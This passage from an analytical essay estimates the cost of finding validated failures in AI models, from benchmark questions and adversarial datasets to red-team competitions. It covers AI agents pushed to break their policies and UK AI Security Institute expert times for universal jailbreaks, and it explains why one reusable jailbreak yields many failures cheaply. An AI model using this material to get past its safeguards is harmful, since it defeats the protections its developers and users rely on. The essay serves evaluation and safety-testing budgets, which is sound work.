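| Questions counted as sound | Number | Attempts per sound question | Prize money per sound question |
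|---|---|---|---|
| All public questions | 2,500 | 28 | $200 |
| All except the 15.4% that experts dispute | 2,115 | 33 | $236 |
| Accepted or repaired by Zhai and colleagues | 1,811 | 39 | $276 |
| Accepted by Zhai and colleagues as released | 668 | 105 | $749 |

The $749 is probably too high. Zhai and colleagues classed questions as uncertain if the subject made them hard to check objectively, so these questions are not necessarily wrong. Many of the repairs may also have changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score.

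The changes in model scores give a rough estimate of how many questions or answers were really broken. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version overall, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer was wrong. If scores on the other items stayed the same, about a quarter of the items in the comparison were broken. If the same share held for the 1,811 accepted or repaired questions, about 1,360 would have been sound as released, at a cost of roughly $370 each.

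The $276 price per sound question is too low because it leaves out the cost of the repairs. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and other experts chose or combined them. If each repair took three hours of expert time at $50 an hour, the price would rise by about $95, to $371. More careful review at the start might have cost less than the repairs.

The audit itself warrants some caution. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops language models, and they used model answers to help find suspicious questions. This method is more likely to flag a question when several models agree on an answer other than the recorded one, so the corrections may favor answers that models already give. Experts made the final decisions, which should limit this effect.

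### What current models score

HLE questions also lose value as models improve. The news article *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) gives initial scores of 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 8% for its o1 model. These scores were low partly because the questions had to defeat models of that generation. By March 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the leaderboard with 38.3%. Stronger models have come out since, so the best score at the end of 2026 is probably much higher.

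A model that scores 38.3% still gets about 1,540 of the public questions wrong according to the official answer key. Dividing the prize fund by that number gives $324 per remaining failure, before removing questions with bad answers. Correcting those answers would reduce the number of failures further. If Gemini 3 Pro gained as much as the models in the audit, it would score about 45% to 48% on the verified version.

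### A safety failure in 2022

There is no answer key for checking a safety failure, so someone has to write a policy on what the model must not do, and validators have to apply it.

The injury classifier study by Ziegler and colleagues is an early example with unusually good records of working time. To count as a failure, a sentence had to introduce a new injury at least as bad as a bruise or cut, or reveal that an existing injury was worse than it had seemed, and the classifier had to miss it. A longer document covered difficult cases such as illness and death, both of which counted as injuries.

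The contractors came mainly from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Surge, a data-labeling company. They clocked in before starting, and the software clocked them out after five minutes of inactivity. Long breaks should therefore have little effect on the averages of 13 minutes per failure before adversarial training and 26 minutes after it.

Validators confirmed an injury in 84% of the 1,584 rewritten examples in the final test. It is not entirely clear whether the published times are averages over all of these examples or only the confirmed ones. If they include the rejected examples, the time per validated failure rises from 13 to about 15 minutes for the first classifier and from 26 to about 31 for the last, assuming the 84% rate applies to both.

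Disputes were much more common on adversarial examples than on ordinary ones (10.2% versus 0.4%). Even with two judgments per example and a third for disputes, each validated failure needs only about 2.5 judgments. If each judgment took 30 seconds, checking would add a little over a minute per failure. A clear policy that people without special training can apply keeps the cost of checking low.

Ziegler and colleagues could not report hourly pay because another company handled the labeling. When they released the results, however, they estimated that 13 minutes of contractor time cost about $8. At that rate, finding a failure of the final classifier would cost about $16, excluding the cost of checking it.

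Ziegler and colleagues estimate that about three in 100,000 of the sentences that the first classifier let through contained an injury. A team sampling these sentences at random would have to read around 33,000 to find one failure. At ten seconds each, that would take about 92 hours, over 400 times as long as the 13 minutes a contractor needed. The estimate is based on only two missed injuries, so the real ratio could be very different.

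The two methods also find different failures. Contractors could write anything, including sentences the story generator would almost never produce. A team that wants to know what will go wrong in normal use may still need the random sample.

The classifier was a 304-million-parameter model, tiny by current standards, and it only had to recognize injuries. So the 13 and 26 minutes are a poor guide to how long it takes to find failures in a modern chatbot or agent.

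### Competitions and prizes

Public competitions produce many more attempts and successes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break specific policies. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as using software. The participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about once every 29 attempts.

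On average, each participant made roughly 900 attempts and found 31 violations. If each attempt took one minute, which is a guess, participants spent 30,000 hours in total, or 29 minutes per violation. A competition can therefore produce thousands of failures even when individual failures are slow to find.

The competition's published success rates for individual models are violations divided by user sessions, so they aren't comparable with the 3.4% of attempts that succeeded overall. Differences between the models may also reflect who attacked them, since a model that attracts the most skilled participants will look weaker than it is.

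A smaller contest in 2026 shows why prize money can be a bad measure of cost. *APort Vault* (2026) reports on an online bank where participants tried to make a payment agent send money to a recipient its policy did not allow. The first two levels were for practice, and the other three carried prizes of $500, $1,000 and $5,000.

After removing empty submissions and a few that contained personal information, the organizers counted 4,371 attacks in 1,128 sessions. Of these, 853 targeted the hardest level, and none succeeded, so the organizers kept the $5,000 and the participants' work on that level went unpaid.

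If the organizers had paid an hourly wage instead, they would have paid for all 853 attempts without getting a failure, so the cost per validated failure would have been undefined.

The failed attempts give a rough lower limit on the cost. If they were independent and equally likely to succeed, the true success rate is probably below 0.35%, which means at least 280 or so attempts per success on average. The limit is only rough because participants learn from earlier attempts and some are better than others. The system also had an authorization layer outside the language model, so the result reflects the cost of getting a forbidden payment through the whole system more than the cost of misleading the model.

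HLE had a fixed prize fund, so accepting twice as many questions would have halved the prize money per question without reducing the time needed to write each one. If a sponsor instead pays a fixed amount for each success, the price per success stays the same however long participants work.

### One attack can produce many failures

A *jailbreak* is an attack that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. A *universal jailbreak* works across a range of such requests. Once someone has found one, producing another failure may take little more than choosing another request.

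The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, uses experts to look for universal jailbreaks and has found at least one in every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find an attack that worked on biological misuse requests for one model, and over seven hours for the other.

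These times are per reusable attack, so they are not directly comparable with the injury study's 26 minutes per failure. In the cost formula, developing the attack is part of the fixed cost, and the cost of writing each further attempt falls almost to zero. Most of the cost of each additional failure is then checking.

Suppose the experts earn $100 an hour, so the ten-minute attack costs about $17 to develop and the seven-hour attack costs $700. Suppose also that a project uses each attack on 125 requests, and that a specialist paid at the same rate spends ten minutes checking each answer and confirms 100 real failures.

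| | Ten-minute attack | Seven-hour attack |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the attack | $17 | $700 |
| Checking 125 answers | $2,083 | $2,083 |
| **Cost per validated failure, if the project needs 100** | **$21** | **$28** |
| **Cost per validated failure, if the project needs one** | **$38** | **$721** |

The last row assumes that the project checks only as many answers as it needs, which is 1.25 on average. The attack that took 42 times as long to develop raises the cost per failure by only a third if the project collects 100 failures, but multiplies it by about 19 if the project collects just one.

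Which count is more useful depends on the purpose. Someone training a filter may want 100 harmful answers on different subjects. A developer trying to fix the model may learn little from the last 99, because all 100 depend on the same weakness and one fix could stop them. For that developer, the attack is the better unit, and it costs $700 plus the cost of enough checking to be sure it works.

The agent competition shows how much reusing attacks can raise the success rate. Its participants succeeded on about 3% of all their attempts. Yet *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that a single query was enough to cause violations for 20% to 60% of the target behaviors, and that ten queries raised that to nearly 100% for most models. These higher rates probably come from repeating attacks that had already worked. A buyer can use them to estimate the cost of using an existing attack,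 but they leave out the many failed attempts that went into finding it.

The Institute's ten-minute figure has a similar problem. The expert found and applied a weakness that was already public. If someone else spent five hours discovering it, the total time was over five hours, and the real difference between the two models was much smaller than it looks.

Failures on dangerous requests are hard to validate without specialists. The Institute looks for attacks that produce information roughly as accurate as a similar model would give without safeguards. It cautions that a model's compliance rate doesn't show whether its answers are accurate or usable by a beginner. An answer that sounds dangerous is only an apparent failure until it is checked, and checking it may take a specialist, who costs more than the crowd workers who checked *Adversarial NLI*.

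Hiring less experienced attackers may not save money either. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. If a novice took ten times as long at a third of the hourly wage, the attack would cost more than three times as much.

### Which times compare like with like

The increase from ten minutes to seven hours looks much larger than the doubling in the injury study, but the Institute compares only one attack on each of two models. It doesn't name the developers, so the models may come from different companies with very different safeguards.

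*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by one of the Institute's researchers, reports that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while others took about five hours. The type of request made a bigger difference. Jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

The Decoder reports that the Institute more recently took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in 2026. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. This time isn't directly comparable with the earlier seven hours, which was for biological requests, so the two figures don't show that safeguards stopped improving after 2025. OpenAI also changed its safeguards after the test, and the Institute could not confirm how well the final version worked.

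| Comparison | Expert or contractor time | What differs besides the target's robustness |
|---|---|---|
| First and last injury classifier, Ziegler and colleagues | 13 and 26 minutes per failure | Little, because of random assignment |
| Two models released six months apart, UK AI Security Institute | 10 minutes and over 7 hours per reusable attack | Possibly the developer, and one attack was already public |
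| Latest models from different providers, Davies | About 30 minutes and 5 hours per reusable attack | The developer |
| Two types of request to one model, Davies | About 10 minutes and 5 hours per reusable attack | The type of request |
| GPT-5.5, The Decoder | 6 hours per reusable attack | No comparable time for an earlier model |

Of these, only the injury study isolates the effect of changing the model, as the four-model randomized trial did for question answering. The Institute's pair of tests is the next best evidence, because both used biological requests and ended with attacks that worked about equally well. It supports the claim that at least one developer made a model much harder to attack, but it can't show that the effort needed to attack new models generally rises 40-fold every six months.

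A more capable model isn't necessarily more expensive to attack. Using results from the agent competition, the Institute found that scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. It attributes stronger safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them. A team budgeting for safety tests should therefore ask what protections the new model has.

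Even repeated tests of one model can give misleading times. After an expert finds an attack, using it again takes minutes, so a second test by the same person would make the model look much weaker. Once the attack is published, other testers can reuse it just as quickly. To measure how long it takes to find a new weakness, the Institute would need experts who don't already know a working attack, and it would have to test each model at about the same time after release.

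## What the extra money buys

Kiela and colleagues put the price of an adversarial example at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for an ordinary one. They give two reasons why the higher price might be justified. Adversarial test sets may stay useful for longer, in which case the extra cost "could turn out to be a bargain". Each example may also be worth more to researchers, which they call a "research bet".

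Some early evidence supported paying more for adversarial examples. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of the SNLI and MultiNLI training data with the same number of examples from *Adversarial NLI*, performance improved, especially with small training sets. But comparing equal numbers of examples favors the more expensive kind. If an adversarial example costs twice as much, it has to be more useful than two ordinary ones. Kiela and colleagues concede that adversarial data may not be useful for training in general, and they recommend mixing it with ordinary data.

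### One round of training data

Kaushik and colleagues tested the value of adversarial training data in a randomized study of question answering. They assigned 741 writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions on the same pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000, including pilots.

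Writers earned $0.15 per question, plus another $0.15 if it fooled the model. The sizes of the published datasets give a rough estimate of the pay per apparent fooling example. The last two rows are calculations.

| | BERT | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct answers before the study | 73.1% | 74.2% |
| Questions written | about 50,000 | about 50,000 |
| Apparent fooling examples in the datasets | 13,590 | 17,468 |
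| Fooling rate | 27% | 35% |
| Pay per apparent fooling example | $0.70 | $0.58 |

These figures are pay per apparent fooling example, not per validated one, because other workers checked only about 20% of the questions. If half of the apparent fooling examples were sound, as in *Adversarial NLI*, the pay per sound example would be $1.40 for BERT and $1.16 for ELECTRA. Each group had roughly 250 writers, so a few prolific ones could account for some of the gap between the two models' fooling rates.

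Kaushik and colleagues then trained several models on equal numbers of questions of each kind. The next table gives the share of exactly correct answers for RoBERTa after training on about 11,300 questions from the BERT part of the study. "All attempts" means a random sample of the adversarial writers' questions, whether or not they fooled BERT. The pay figures are calculations.

| | Fooling examples only | All attempts | Ordinary questions |
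|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per question | $0.70 | $0.19 | $0.15 |
| AdversarialQA, RoBERTa part | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Adversarial training data helped a lot on AdversarialQA, whose questions were also written to fool a model. On 11 of 12 other tests, RoBERTa scored higher when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on fooling examples. The exception was DROP, whose writers had also tried to beat a model.

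The fooling examples were the most expensive questions, but a random sample of all attempts, failed and successful, did better on all 12 of the broader tests at about a quarter of the pay per question. A team collecting training data on these terms would waste money by discarding the failed attempts.

Some of this difference may come from the lack of checking. A wrongly highlighted answer usually counts as fooling the model, so the fooling examples probably contain more bad answers than the random sample does. Full validation might have narrowed the gap, but it would have raised the price.

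Another likely cause is that writers learned which questions to avoid. Of the 1,130 fooling questions in BERT's development set, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary ones. BERT was probably good at dates, so writers asked about other things. A model trained only on fooling questions sees few examples of a very common kind of question.

Mixing the new questions with the 23,100 original training examples reduced the harm. RoBERTa scored 66.6% on SQuAD with ordinary questions added, 65.3% with the random sample of attempts added, and 58.2% with only the fooling examples added.

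The comparison looks worse for adversarial data when spending is equal. At $0.70 each, 11,330 fooling examples cost about $7,950 in pay. The same amount would buy 53,000 ordinary questions.

### Twenty rounds

Wallace and colleagues argued that one round was too short a test. Their twenty-round study compared ordinary data, data collected against a fixed model, and data collected against a model retrained after every round. Writers facing the retrained model had to keep finding new weaknesses.

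To compare the results, eight researchers wrote 1,000 new test statements about the same ten passages, without trying to fool a model. Wallace and colleagues removed 21 that too many crowd workers had labeled differently. After twenty rounds, the model trained on data from the retrained setting labeled 84.4% of the remaining statements correctly. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary model was about 79% accurate. Individual crowd workers averaged 93.2%.

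The adversarial statements were longer and more varied, and contained fewer accidental clues to the label. A model given the statement without the passage predicted the label correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for ordinary statements.

Ordinary data produced the more accurate model for the first four rounds, but its gains then levelled off while adversarial data continued to help. This fits the result from Kaushik and colleagues, who collected only one round.

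Wallace and colleagues estimate that adversarial examples cost about twice as much as ordinary ones, because people take longer to write and check them. They argue that a few adversarial examples are still better value than many ordinary ones. Since each ordinary round costs half as much, the fair comparison is between a given number of adversarial rounds and twice as many ordinary ones. The table rests on the assumption that more data never makes a model worse.

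| Ordinary rounds | Adversarial rounds for the same money | Better buy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Ordinary |
| 8 | 4 | Ordinary |
| 20 | 10 | Adversarial, if it has passed about 79% by round 10 |
| 40 | 20 | Adversarial, unless ordinary data gains another five points after levelling off |

Adversarial data is therefore plausibly better value than ordinary data, but only for large budgets. A team with a budget up to the price of about 4,400 ordinary statements, or eight rounds, would have done better with ordinary data. The cost of retraining the target model after each round would raise the break-even point somewhat.

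Using only ten passages probably helped the adversarial method. Each group wrote 1,100 statements per passage, whereas each SNLI writer produced three per premise. Writers who weren't trying to fool a model may have run out of obvious things to say about the yellow fever experiments or Michael Faraday's childhood. With thousands of passages, ordinary data might keep improving the model for much longer.

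The gains on the ten passages also did not carry over to other texts. All three final models did about as well as the model that Wallace and colleagues started from on the MultiNLI test set and on HANS, which tests whether models rely too much on shared words.

The data also helped a different model, though less. ALBERT, which the writers had never tried to fool, reached 85.8% accuracy with data from the retrained setting and 83.1% with ordinary data. That is 16% fewer errors, compared with 26% fewer for RoBERTa. A team that expects to replace its model soon should base its budget on the 16% figure.

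### Why three rounds may be enough in theory

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked how far repeated rounds can reduce a model's errors in principle. In their theoretical setup, each round starts with a newly trained model. Annotators then find a perfectly representative sample of its errors, and the organizers add these to the data for the next round. At the end, the models from all rounds vote on each answer.

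Let ε be the largest share of its training data that a newly trained model gets wrong. If the original data represents the cases that matter, the first model errs on at most ε of them. Those errors make up half of the second model's training data. The second model gets at most ε of that data wrong, so it repeats at most 2ε of the first model's errors. The two models are therefore both wrong on at most 2ε² of all cases.

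The same reasoning gives at most 3ε² for the first and third models and 6ε² for the second and third. The majority vote is wrong only when at least two of the three models are wrong, so its error is at most 11ε². If ε is 1%, three rounds reduce the error from 1% to at most 0.11%.

Shirali and colleagues prove that further rounds cannot guarantee a much lower error. In some cases the error stays at or above ε²/8, regardless of the number of rounds or how the organizers weight the data and the votes. A later model can get examples wrong that an earlier one got right, and the vote does not always correct these errors.

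This result concerns the worst case, and 11ε² is 88 times as large as ε²/8, so extra rounds could still bring large practical gains. It therefore doesn't justify stopping after three rounds. Most real projects also retrain a single model on all the data instead of taking a vote among several models. The improvement that Wallace and colleagues found after round three doesn't contradict the theorem.

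In other respects the theory is too optimistic, because it assumes unlimited data, annotators who find every kind of error, and a model that could in principle get everything right. Shirali and colleagues also simulated the process by reweighting existing examples from SNLI and an image dataset. The error stopped falling before it reached zero, even though a perfect score was possible.

No model can learn ambiguous examples whose labels are essentially random, so these examples keep turning up as errors and the organizers keep adding them to the data. Shirali and colleagues show that they can become a substantial share of the data if their frequency exceeds ε. Later rounds therefore need better checking, even as successes become harder to find.

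A more elaborate design can reduce the error to the order of ε³. It runs three rounds of annotation, combines the resulting models, uses their joint errors to start three more rounds, and then repeats the process once. That takes nine rounds instead of three, and nobody seems to have tried it with human writers.

### How long a test lasts, and whether it is fair

A test that costs three times as much has to last three times as long to cost the same per year. The difference can be smaller if replacing a test has costs besides data collection. Suppose an ordinary test costs $5,000 to collect, an adversarial one costs $15,000, and introducing either takes $20,000 of staff time. The totals are $25,000 and $35,000, so the adversarial test only has to last 40% longer.

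There is some evidence on how quickly adversarial tests stop being difficult for models. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, scored four such tests by how much better skilled people did than skilled models, with a penalty for questions on which experts disagreed. A score below zero means models had the advantage.

TrickMe, a set of trivia questions, had the highest score against models from 2020, but its score fell sharply over the next four years. FM2, a fact-checking set, and Bamboogle, which asks two-step general knowledge questions, had negative scores from 2022 onward. The score of Sung and colleagues' dataset, AdvQA, fell least and was the highest in 2024.

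However, AdvQA's result is weak evidence of how long its questions stay difficult. Its writers produced them in 2023, so most of the five-year record comes from testing older models on newer questions. The project kept only 182 of 399 questions. The $1,100 in prizes for writers and players comes to about $6 per question kept, excluding the cost of editing and of paying crowd workers to answer.

None of the four was an ordinary test, so the study can't show whether adversarial tests last longer than ordinary ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) recommends adversarial collection and regular updates to keep a test useful. It also found that a large test set was one of the strongest predictors that models had not yet reached the ceiling, so a team could perhaps get a similar benefit by spending the same money on a larger ordinary test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of evaluation methods,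 treats it as an open question whether the useful life of benchmarks is getting shorter.

A long-lasting test is also not worth the extra money if it ranks models unfairly. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a range of models on ordinary data and tested them on *Adversarial NLI* and AdversarialQA. Both datasets were harder for every model. But RoBERTa, the model annotators tried to fool in the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored around chance.

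This test would therefore exaggerate a rival model's advantage over RoBERTa. And if most models are guessing, the test is little help in determining which of them is better, however much it cost to build.

Phang and colleagues have stronger evidence about a related method, in which software removes the examples that are easy for a chosen model. When they tried this with 18 models, the ranking of the models changed depending on which one did the filtering, and the remaining examples were the ones on which human annotators disagreed most. No writers took part in that experiment, so it doesn't prove that human adversarial data has the same faults. Phang and colleagues draw no strong conclusion about human collection because they had only two datasets and two target models to examine.

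Using several target models should reduce the unfairness, though it may make successful fooling examples rarer and more expensive. Kiela and colleagues recommend keeping the tests from earlier rounds and adding good ordinary ones, which costs much less than collecting a new round.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated either training experiment with a current large language model. The closest recent evidence is about hard examples in general. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) used a form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers the same question several times and learns from the difference between its better and worse answers.

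Researchers measured how often each model solved each of 7,473 grade-school math problems, then trained the model on a tenth of them. The table shows how many percentage points each choice of problems added to the model's test score.

| | Easiest tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 |

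Training on hard problems worked far better than training on easy ones, but a random selection better represents ordinary annotation, and it achieved 86% to 97% of the gain from hard problems. It was also cheaper to produce, because Pikus and colleagues needed the correct answers to all 7,473 problems to find the hardest tenth, whereas a random tenth requires only about 750 answers. Hard examples had a larger advantage on a second task, tracking objects as people swap them, but each training set for that task had only about a dozen problems.

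The training method also affects which fooling examples are useful. If the model gets a question wrong every time, there is no difference between its answers to learn from, so the best examples are ones it sometimes gets right. A project collecting data for this kind of training should therefore run the target model several times on each attempt, and perhaps pay a smaller bonus for questions it never solves.

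These problems came from existing datasets and had answers that software could check. Human writers might find weaknesses that no existing dataset covers, which would make their examples more valuable than this experiment suggests. They might also produce the narrow, unbalanced collections that hurt the models in the Kaushik study.

### When to stop

A project should stop collecting adversarial examples when the next batch costs more than the likely improvement is worth, or when spending the same money on ordinary data would bring more improvement. The first condition requires at least a rough price for the improvement.

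Suppose a team would pay $1,000 for each percentage point of accuracy and collects validated fooling examples in batches of 500. The costs below are based on the pay per example for the four increasingly robust models in the synthetic-data trial, but the accuracy gains are invented.

| Batch | Cost per example | Cost of batch | Expected gain | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.43 | $715 | 3 points | $238 |
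| 2 | $1.79 | $895 | 2 points | $448 |
| 3 | $2.67 | $1,335 | 1 point | $1,335 |
| 4 | $3.49 | $1,745 | 0.5 points | $3,490 |

The team should stop after the second batch. Over the four batches, the cost per example rises only 2.4-fold, but the cost per point rises almost fifteenfold because each batch also helps less. A budget based only on the cost per example would leave out most of that increase.

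The gain is harder to measure than the cost. On a test of about 1,000 examples, an accuracy near 84% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a one-point gain from a single round could easily be noise. It's safer to measure the trend over several rounds, on a test that writers did not build by fooling the target model.

Applying the rule too early can also be a mistake. A team that compared the two methods after each of the first four rounds of the Wallace study would have abandoned adversarial collection just before it began to give better results than ordinary collection. Continuing to collect a little ordinary data alongside the adversarial data would let the team see when ordinary data stops helping.

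Adding examples to a test set makes the accuracy estimate more precise. When accuracy is near 50%, 1,000 examples give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and halving that error takes 4,000 examples. At $3.49 each, the additional 3,000 would cost about $10,500 in writers' pay. That is worth spending only if the team needs to distinguish between models with very close scores.

A team looking for weaknesses to fix should care about the cost of finding the next new one. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a standard estimate of the chance that the next validated fooling example will reveal a new weakness, which is the number of weaknesses seen exactly once divided by the number of validated examples so far. In the invented project described earlier, five of the ten validated examples exploited the same weakness, and the other five each exploited a different one. The chance is therefore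 5/10, so at $3.10 per example, the next new weakness should cost about $6.20. If only one of the ten had exploited a weakness not shared with any other example, the next new weakness would cost about $31.

The estimate doesn't work before the first success. The 853 failed attempts on the hardest level of the payment-agent contest could have meant that a success was close or that it was thousands of attempts away. A team therefore needs to set a spending limit in advance.
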